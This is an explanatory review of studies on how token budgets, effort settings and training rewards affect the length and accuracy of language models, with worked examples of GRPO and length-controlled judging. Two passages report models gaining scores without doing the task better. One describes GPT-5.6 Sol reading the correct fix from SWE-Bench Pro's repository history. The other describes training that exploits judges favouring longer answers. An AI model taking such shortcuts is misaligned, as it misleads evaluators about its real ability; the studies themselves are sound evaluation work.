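*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with much larger token budgets than benchmarks usually allow. Most of the researchers work at the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. Their main tests covered five benchmarks and six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They also reused results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models.

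In the main tests, each model attempted each task ten times, with a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. The budget covered both input and output, and the agent's history counted again each time the model read it, so the model wrote far fewer tokens than that. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary written by the model. This technique, called context compaction, lets an attempt continue beyond the model's input limit.

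A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the software showed whether each answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, gave a partial score. In the other half, the software confirmed only that it had saved the answer. An attempt ended early if another model judged at least three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

On most of the benchmarks, an attempt counted as solved if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it. The resulting curves can never fall, so they don't show when a model abandons a right answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on the medical benchmark, where models reached good answers and then made them worse.

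#### Gains beyond the usual budget

The five benchmarks test expert-level mathematics (FrontierMath), difficult questions from many academic fields (Humanity's Last Exam), work in a command-line terminal (TerminalBench), changes to real software projects (SWE-Bench Pro) and medical conversations (HealthBench). The table compares accuracy at the largest budget that evaluators typically use with accuracy at the study's limit. The fifth column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget, so that the gains are comparable.

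| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 | One of six without feedback, two with it |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 | All six |
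| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 | Some |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

"Still improving" means a gain of at least 1 point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points from the last doubling.

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond the usual level would add little to scores on the two software benchmarks. The SWE-Bench Pro result is consistent with this, since nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. On TerminalBench, however, the gain was small mainly because the budget rose by only 37%. The score rose more steeply with budget there than on Humanity's Last Exam.

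The FrontierMath gain is less certain than the others. The test had only 12 problems, so each was worth 8.3 points, and the gain varied between models by almost as much as the average gain.

In the cybersecurity tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 hacking exercises. Five models also attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack, with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving at that limit. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model, at a high one.

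#### Resubmission and feedback

The larger budgets let models think for longer and submit more answers. McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from resubmitting as the difference, in percentage points, between the share of attempts solved by any submission and the share solved by the first.

| Benchmark | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
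| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Without feedback, these gains resemble pass@k, because a task counts as solved if any one of several answers is right. A user who received all the submissions would still have to decide which one to trust. A small pilot by the researchers suggests that a language model can do much of this selection on some benchmarks.

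Feedback had a statistically significant effect only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. It nearly tripled the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where a model told that its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another. Programmers with good tests and mathematicians with a proof checker have this kind of feedback, but people who ask hard factual questions usually don't.

These figures also help separate the effect of resubmitting from that of working longer. On FrontierMath without feedback, the larger budget added 11.4 points, while all submissions after the first added 5.3. At least 6.1 points must therefore have come from first submissions made after more than a million tokens. This is direct evidence that long attempts can succeed, though those points amount to less than one problem out of 12. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, the larger budget added 8.3 points and resubmission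 added 9.3, so resubmission could explain the whole gain.

Most attempts ended before the budget ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 68.7% ended with a right answer, 31.0% ended because the model was repeating itself, and only 0.3% used up their tokens. A larger budget cannot help an attempt that ends before reaching the limit, so a curve may be flat because models stopped early, even if more work would have helped. On TerminalBench, where the curves were still rising, 34.5% of attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

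#### One long attempt or ten shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also divided the same total budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. At the study's limits, this raised the average score from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 65.7% to 72.0% on TerminalBench. It added only 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

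Ten attempts did better than one once the total reached about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the other three benchmarks, it took a total of several million tokens, probably because an attempt needs a lot of work before it can succeed at all. The comparison favours separate attempts because it assumes someone can recognise the right answer among ten.

Newer models gained less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved more problems with one long attempt than with ten shorter ones.

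#### Differences between model generations

To find out how newer models had improved, McFadyen and colleagues looked at the tasks each model solved in at least two attempts. Newer models solved more such tasks on all five main benchmarks and the hacking exercises, and solved them more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. They used fewer output tokens per solution on four of the six, but not clearly fewer on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

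A small fixed token budget can hide progress because some tasks that only newer models can solve take many tokens. On FrontierMath, accuracy levelled off at smaller token budgets for the two oldest models than for most of the others. Newer models may have seen some of the benchmark's public problems in training, which would exaggerate the difference.

### Gains that depend on the task

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft study (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models, five of them reasoning models, on eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, calendar planning, mazes, maps and two classic computer science problems. It found large differences between tasks. Reasoning models did better on every task, but those that wrote more were not always more accurate. On the 2025 AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored within 3 points of each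 other, although R1 used at least five times as many tokens.

As calendar problems got harder, models kept writing more and lost relatively little accuracy. But in the travelling salesman problem, where the model must find the shortest route through a set of points, token use levelled off after about the sixth difficulty level, while accuracy fell quickly.

Balachandran and colleagues called GPT-4o, a model without reasoning training, up to 256 times per problem and used a perfect checker to pick out any right answer. On AIME 2025, the share of problems solved rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of calls, so going from 64 calls to 256 added about as much as going from 1 to 4. Repeated calls raised accuracy on easy travelling salesman problems from 42% to 95% but made no significant difference on hard ones.

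If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, 256 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success, but when p is zero, more attempts don't help.

### Effort settings in 2026

Most users control test-time compute through an effort setting. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for Claude Opus 4.8 on two sets of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples.

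| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | Not completed | Not completed |

On ARC-AGI-2, going from low to medium effort added 9.5 points and raised the cost by 42%, while going from medium to high added 0.4 points and raised the cost by another 15%. On ARC-AGI-1, the maximum setting cost more than twice as much as high effort and added half a point. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such levelling off as typical.

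ARC-AGI-3 puts the model in unfamiliar interactive environments, where it must learn how things work by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it wrote for itself, while the other also preserves its reasoning from earlier requests.

| Effort | Standard scaffold | Total cost | Scaffold that preserves reasoning | Total cost |
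|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard scaffold, higher effort helped a great deal, although turning reasoning off beat low effort. With the other scaffold, low effort already solved almost everything, so higher effort could add little. Maximum effort was also the cheapest setting with both scaffolds, probably because the model thought more before each action and so took fewer actions, each of which requires it to reread its history. A higher effort setting can therefore reduce the total number of tokens.

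#### Tasks lost at higher effort

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared the effort settings of eight current models on mathematics, science and two benchmarks for coding agents. Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On one of the agent benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's total fell from 76 to 73 of 89 tasks when it moved from high to extra-high effort, because it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before.

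Chance could explain this result, so it does not show that the extra effort did harm. Each agent ran once per task and setting, and if each of the 13 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. Sun and colleagues ran a separate set of tasks four times each and found such reversals about as often as expected by chance.

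The extra cost is better established. On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, Sun and colleagues found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on one benchmark rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because it made 28.4 calls per task instead of 14.7. Higher effort seems to multiply the work on easy and hard tasks alike. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

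Higher effort can also make a model more likely to find an existing answer. The software projects in SWE-Bench Pro came with a history that could include the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. With the history removed and internet access restricted, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Some of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning therefore probably came from reading the fix.

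Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and raising it only after a check shows that the answer is wrong. This approach did at least as well as always using the highest setting. Like the feedback in McFadyen and colleagues' tests, it requires a reliable check.

#### Better models that write less

Raising a model's effort setting can improve its score, even though the best models write less than weaker ones. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested ten models on 125 interactive visual puzzles. At medium effort, the correlation between success rates and the logarithm of thinking tokens was −0.75. GPT-6 Astra was the strongest and used 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used 24,015 and solved 32.0%. Of the four models tested with higher effort settings, only some improved.

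OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra used substantially fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of exploiting software flaws and succeeded on more of the tasks, 42.4% compared with 30.3%. These models differ in more than output length, so the comparisons do not show that any of them would improve by writing less.

### A trading test with no reliable gain

Extra computation helps most when the answer follows from the information in the question. Stock prices are a contrasting case. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) had three models score the same 100 American stocks on 241 trading days in 2024. The models received price data, news with company names, or news with the names removed. Trades followed a fixed rule of buying the ten highest-scoring stocks, betting against the ten lowest and holding each position for five days.

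Chen and Wang compared low reasoning effort with no reasoning, or with the minimum setting for the model whose reasoning could not be turned off. After trading costs, low effort did better in six of the nine comparisons and worse in three, but all nine estimates were compatible with no effect.

The results were also compatible with large effects. The biggest estimate was a gain of 6.2 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day, with a confidence interval from −7.2 to +19.6. Over 241 days, that interval adds up to anything from a 17% loss to a 47% gain. The study could easily have missed a benefit large enough to matter to investors. Chen and Wang recognise this and decline to conclude that the effect is zero.

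The amount of extra reasoning was sometimes tiny. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 90 reasoning tokens per low-effort task, and each task involved scoring 25 stocks. DeepSeek's model averaged about 22,000 tokens per task across its three reasoning settings, so its results are better evidence about length. On news without names, low effort reduced the DeepSeek model's returns by 9.0 basis points a day (interval −16.2 to −1.8) in three repeated runs covering 48 of the dates, but the estimate for the same comparison over the full year was +1.4 basis points. The apparent harm may therefore depend on which dates the researchers repeated.

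*Quant-Arena* (2026) had nine models develop trading strategies at every effort setting they supported. For six of them, the highest setting did not give the best score. Claude Opus, for example, scored 44.28 at medium and 41.39 at maximum. But the models had about four settings each, so if effort made no difference, the highest setting would score best for only about two of the nine, and it did so for three. The result is more consistent with extra effort having no benefit than with it doing harm.

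*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no significant change in performance as effort rose on two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs.

### Puzzles on which models write less

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) reported that reasoning models write less on the hardest problems, even with most of their token budget unused. It tested models on four puzzles with adjustable difficulty. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length.

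Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without long reasoning, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds of model scored close to zero on the hardest ones. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, then began to write less near the point where accuracy collapsed. The researchers took this decline as a sign of a basic limit on how well reasoning scales.

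#### Answers too long to write

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, mainly objects that some puzzles demanded more output than the models could produce. At about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but 13 disks would take about 82,000. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves 15 disks, they mostly succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for a precise success rate.

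He also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together, and a boat that holds three is too small for six or more pairs. The original study had marked the models wrong on the puzzles that had no solution.

Shojaee and colleagues removed both groups of puzzles from a later version of their paper. They replied that most of the failures remained, because models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks, where the solution has only 100 to 250 moves. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at about move 40. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit. He suggests that the models cut their answers short to avoid long lists, but that would not explain a wrong move at about move 40.

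#### Results of later tests

Later experiments support part of each side's case. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time to keep each output short. The model still struggled with Tower of Hanoi puzzles at around 8 disks, but it solved solvable River Crossing puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no truncated outputs on Hanoi puzzles with a 30,000-token limit, which also suggests that the limit was not the main cause of failure.

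Accumulated small errors better explain much of the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of puzzles with 8 disks, which take 255 moves. If an error is equally likely at every move, that implies an error rate of about 0.7% per move. The same rate predicts 43% success with 7 disks and 3% with 9, which looks like a sudden collapse even though the model is equally reliable at every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a model of accumulating random errors fits results on a version of the puzzle with relabelled disks. Accumulating errors would also explain why giving models the solution method did not help in Shojaee and colleagues' study, since the method does not make each move more reliable.

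A constant error rate cannot fully explain the failures, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks. Random token sampling is not the only source of errors either, since R1 still failed at 8 disks when the researchers turned the randomness off.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows that the length of a solution is not itself a barrier. Its system solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, by dividing the work into many short calls and checking them against one another. Using a large number of tokens this way worked, whereas a single long output would almost certainly have failed.

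None of this explains why models write less when problems become very hard. The length of the required answer is probably not the only reason, because some newer models do the same in mathematics. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on failed attempts at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 31,300 to 19,900. Kimi K2.6, however, wrote more at the hardest level than at the easiest. The study's simplest interpretation of the decline is that models abandon lines of reasoning sooner on hard problems. When a model does write less, a larger budget alone will do little, because the model is not using the budget it already has.

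### Rising curves and wrong long answers

Accuracy can rise with the token budget even if long answers are usually wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and any answer that exceeds the budget scores zero.

| Tokens needed to finish | Questions | Right if the model finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50 | 47 (94%) |
| 10,000 | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| 50,000 | 20 | 6 (30%) |

The model gets 47 questions right with a limit of 2,000 tokens, 68 with 10,000, and 74 with 50,000. Each increase helps, even though the longest answers are right less than a third as often as the shortest. A larger budget lets the model finish hard questions without adding tokens to the easy ones. Picking the shorter of two answers to the same question may still be sensible if both are complete.

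A larger token budget may still help a model whose failed attempts are longer than its successful ones. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) found that when Claude Opus 4.6 translated logic into a form that a computer can check, failed attempts typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens as successful ones. The study interprets this as a sign that longer reasoning would add little, but the difficulty of the items could also explain the pattern. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests, the same model was still improving on Humanity's Last Exam at 5 million tokens.

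In the same example, the model uses 1.4 million tokens on the 100 questions when the limit is 50,000 tokens per answer. Lowering the limit to 10,000 cuts the total to 600,000 but loses six right answers, so the higher limit uses about 133,000 extra tokens for each of those six. If the limit is 2,000 and every unfinished answer stops there, the first 47 right answers take about 2,100 tokens each, or about 4,300 counting the tokens wasted on unfinished answers.

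## Training and grading that reward length

A larger token budget helps only if the model uses it, and how much a model writes depends largely on its training. Some training methods unintentionally encourage long answers. Human raters and the models that imitate them may also rate longer answers higher, whether or not they are more accurate.

### Learning from checked answers

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, on questions whose answers a program can check, without first giving it worked solutions to learn from. At each training step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for using the required format. As Raschka explains, the content of the reasoning does not affect the reward.

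DeepSeek's method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the others to the same question. The advantage of answer i, which has reward Rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

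This reward has no explicit term for length, yet R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the same training run, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on both models.

### Whether the growth caused the gain

Training changes much besides output length, so the longer outputs may not have caused the gain in accuracy. The best evidence from R1-Zero's own run that length helped comes from step 8,200 of 10,400, when DeepSeek raised the cap on output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens and both length and accuracy jumped. Some answers evidently needed the extra room, although part of the jump may come from answers that the old cap had cut off.

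*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes a similar pattern in DeepScaleR. Its developers raised the length cap from about 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and performance improved each time. Each stage also gave the model more training, so the higher cap may not explain all of the improvement. Models also don't always write up to the cap. Light-R1's answers settled at about 9,000 tokens under a cap of 24,000.

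In other projects, length and accuracy did not rise together. *Rank-R1* (2025) trained models to rank documents, and their rewards rose without a noticeable increase in response length. The paper suggests that ranking needs less reasoning than mathematics. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) rewarded length directly. The model's answers became much longer, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

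### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that some of the growth comes from a flaw in the usual GRPO formula. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, the formula tells training to maximise

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ

Here G is the number of answers to the question and Lᵢ is the length of answer i in tokens. The ratio ρᵢₜ is the probability that the updated model gives to token t of answer i, divided by the probability before the update. Dividing by Lᵢ spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens, so each token of a long answer gets a smaller share.

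Suppose a model gives two wrong answers to a question, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. Half of all its answers to the question are right, so each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

| | 100-token wrong answer | 1,000-token wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per token with the division | −1/100 = −0.01 | −1/1,000 = −0.001 |
| Weight per token without it | −1 | −1 |

With the division, training discourages each token of the long wrong answer only a tenth as strongly. It also encourages each token of a right answer more when the answer is short. The formula therefore favours short right answers and long wrong ones. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that harder training questions produce more wrong answers, and so push length up until the model can solve most of those questions.

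This is another possible reason why reasoning models' wrong answers tend to be longer, and why Hochlehnert and colleagues found a stronger link between length and error in models trained by reinforcement learning.

#### Removing the division

Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO, drops the division by length and by the standard deviation. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on competition problems with each method. Answers grew longer in both runs as rewards rose, so the flaw does not explain all the growth. But with ordinary GRPO, answers kept growing after rewards began to level off, while Dr. GRPO kept their length under control. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy, so some of the extra length was evidently useless.

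Because the researchers removed both divisions together, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When 1 answer in 16 is right, the standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.5 when half are right, so the first question counts about twice as much as the second. This weighting could also affect length if hard questions tend to get long answers.

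Other researchers disagree about how much the flaw matters. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both right and wrong answers wrote more than one trained only on right answers, as Liu and colleagues' argument predicts. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little influence in GRPO, because the effects of right and wrong answers roughly balance, but matters more in a related method, GSPO. *What Broke & Why* presents Dr. GRPO as one of several established fixes.

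It is also unclear whether the flaw affected R1-Zero. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length, but code can differ from published formulas. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older method whose formula also does not divide by length, and found that all five implementations did.

### Teaching a model to write to length

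Developers can also put length into the reward deliberately. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepScaleR to follow requests for a particular length. Each prompt asked for n tokens of thinking, with n between 100 and 4,000, and the reward was

reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − 0.0003 × |n − actual length|

A right answer that missed the target by 1,000 tokens earned 0.7. In a second version, L1-Max, the target was a maximum length. A right answer exactly at the limit earned 0.5, one 1,000 tokens shorter earned 0.8, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

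On mathematics problems, the trained model's average output length was within about 3% of the requested length. Its accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of length, over requests from 512 to 3,600 tokens. This is better evidence for the value of length than results from budget forcing, because the model was trained to finish within each limit and did not have to answer from interrupted work. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate than its parent model under budget forcing. The experiment did not test requests above 3,600 tokens, so it does not show where the benefit of more tokens ends.

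The training also made short answers more accurate. At about 800 tokens per problem, L1-Max averaged 47.8% on four mathematics tests, compared with 45.6% for the much larger GPT-4o. Naver's *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using the same two rewards with budgets of up to 16,384 tokens.

### Learning from the shortest right answer

In *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025), from Renmin University and Microsoft Research, varied the length of the solutions used to train a model. For each of about 1,300 problems, they collected a short, a medium and a long correct solution, averaging roughly 1,600, 2,500 and 3,800 tokens. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to produce each length on request. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the trained model did worse at the long setting than at the other two. The medium and long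 settings were more useful on harder problems.

They then had this model solve 50,000 more problems at all three settings and kept the shortest correct solution to each. For comparison, they trained another copy of the original model on randomly chosen correct solutions.

| Test | Trained on random right solutions | Trained on shortest right solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.0% (938 tokens) | 95.8% (412 tokens) |
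| MATH-500 | 90.2% (2,670) | 91.5% (1,883) |
| AIME 2024 | 39.3% (7,691) | 43.3% (7,260) |

The shorter solutions used 56% fewer tokens on GSM8K but only 6% fewer on AIME, so the model still wrote long solutions to hard problems. Accuracy did not fall, and the apparent gain on AIME is about one problem out of 30, averaged over five runs.

The shorter solutions may have been better training data for reasons other than length. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o examine 100 of the original problems, it found more rounds of reasoning with errors in the longer solutions, even though they all reached the right answer. A model trained on the longer solutions learns to imitate the mistakes as well as the corrections.

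### Length penalties in 2026

The simplest length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token from the reward. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) applied a penalty of 0.005 per token to a small Llama model. On GSM8K, average length fell from 78 tokens to 29, and accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

Training did increase the model's average reward, from 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209. The penalty was so high that using 49 fewer tokens raised the reward more than the lost accuracy lowered it. A badly chosen penalty can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, but a smaller one might have removed only unnecessary text.

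Length penalties can differ for right and wrong answers. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) cites earlier evidence that penalising length only in right answers can make training more stable. Penalising length in wrong answers may train a model to stop too early on questions that are hard for it.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more selective method called SWAP. It divides the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measures how much each step raises the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. SWAP penalises correct answers that are longer than the median correct answer to the same question, and it applies most of the penalty to the steps that contributed least.

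The table shows average accuracy and length on mathematics, science and coding tests. The Qwen3-14B results do not include coding.

| Model and training | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, L1-Exact | 11,733 | 4,855 | 57.8% | 53.7% |
| R1-Distill-7B, L1-Max | 11,733 | 4,897 | 57.8% | 54.3% |
| R1-Distill-7B, SWAP | 11,733 | 5,872 | 57.8% | 59.5% |
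| R1-Distill-1.5B, SWAP | 9,988 | 4,367 | 42.3% | 46.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, SWAP | 8,325 | 4,324 | 75.9% | 77.6% |

SWAP cut output by half or nearly half, and average accuracy rose for all three models. L1 cut output somewhat more but lowered accuracy, mainly on hard mathematics. On AIME 2024, L1-Exact cut R1-Distill-7B's output from 10,579 tokens to 4,026, and accuracy fell from 52.3% to 43.5%. On the science questions in GPQA, accuracy hardly changed.

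Most of SWAP's accuracy gain came from the rest of its training, not from shortening. When Li and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the same rewards but no length penalty, it reached 45.7% with 6,613 tokens. Adding the penalty cut another 34% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. Qwen3-14B reached 77.4% with 6,975 tokens under ordinary GRPO and 77.6% with 4,324 under SWAP. The penalty therefore removed about a third of the text without measurably reducing accuracy, which is a more modest result than the comparison with the untrained models suggests.

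A penalty could also shorten outputs too much. A cruder one, applied to every step, cut the smallest model's outputs to 2,930 tokens, but its average accuracy was only 42.7%, and it scored 25.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 34.0% with SWAP.

To check that the method was removing the right text, the researchers deleted single steps from correct answers and had the model finish them again. Deleting a step that SWAP rated highly lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, while deleting a low-rated step lowered it by 1.3 points (confidence interval 0 to 3.0). Reasoning models evidently write a good deal of text they could omit, but it is mixed with steps they need.

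### Training a model to start again

Shortening an answer helps little if the model began with the wrong approach. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 128 answers per problem with two models and found that longer answers were less accurate, both overall and on individual problems. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, has no reasoning training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues had found little sign of this pattern in most models without such training, so it may depend on the problems as well as the model.

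When the researchers read answers of different lengths to the same problem, they found that the long ones typically contained a serious early mistake. They tested this by cutting wrong answers off at various points and having the model continue from there. In most cases, continuing from just the first 20% of a wrong answer was much less likely to succeed than starting afresh. This supports the view that a bad start causes both the length and the error.

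Re² trains a model to abandon such starts. The model receives part of an earlier attempt and can either continue to an answer or restart. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A restart earns the estimated chance of eventually getting the answer right,

reward for restarting = c × (1 − sᴿ) / (1 − s)

where c is the share of right answers among continuations of other partial attempts at the same problem, s is the share of restarts among them, and R is the number of rounds allowed, which was five. If 40% are right and 20% restart, the reward is 0.4 × (1 − 0.2⁵)/0.8, or about 0.5. The model then does better to restart whenever continuing has less than a 50% chance of success.

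With Re², restarts rose from 0.5% of attempts to more than 30%. Across five models, average accuracy on five tests was about 3 to 6 points higher with Re² than with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, after training on a similar number of tokens. But in these tests, the Re² models could restart until they gave an answer, so they could use more tokens on each question.

The researchers also compared the methods with the same number of attempts, counting each restart as an attempt and choosing the final answer by majority vote. With few attempts, Re² could be less accurate than DAPO, because many of its attempts ended without an answer. Re² was consistently more accurate only with more than 64 attempts.

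### Judges that prefer longer answers

Many tasks, such as giving advice or explaining an idea, have no answer that a program can check. Developers instead collect judgments about which of two responses is better and train a reward model to predict them. The language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. If the judgments favour longer responses, training will favour them too, even when the extra text doesn't improve accuracy.

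In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) found that much of the increase in reward during training came from longer responses in three settings. Replacing the reward model with a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the models' earlier versions. However, they measured improvement using language models as judges, which may also score longer responses higher. The result shows how easily length could raise such scores, but not that the responses became more useful.

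Benchmarks that use a model as judge also reward length. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model, and the win rate is how often it picks the former. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) changed only the instructions to one GPT-4 model. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be more concise and 64.3% when it was told to be more verbose.

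Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

log-odds of preferring the model = quality + φ × tanh(d/σ) + difficulty

The first term is the difference in quality between the two models, and the last term adjusts for the particular instruction. In the middle term, d is the difference in length, σ is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function makes the effect level off when the difference is very large. Setting d to zero gives the corrected preference.

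Suppose a judge prefers a model's response with 70% probability when it is one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. The log-odds are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, of which length accounts for tanh(1) = 0.76. Subtracting the length term leaves 0.09, which corresponds to a preference probability of about 52%.

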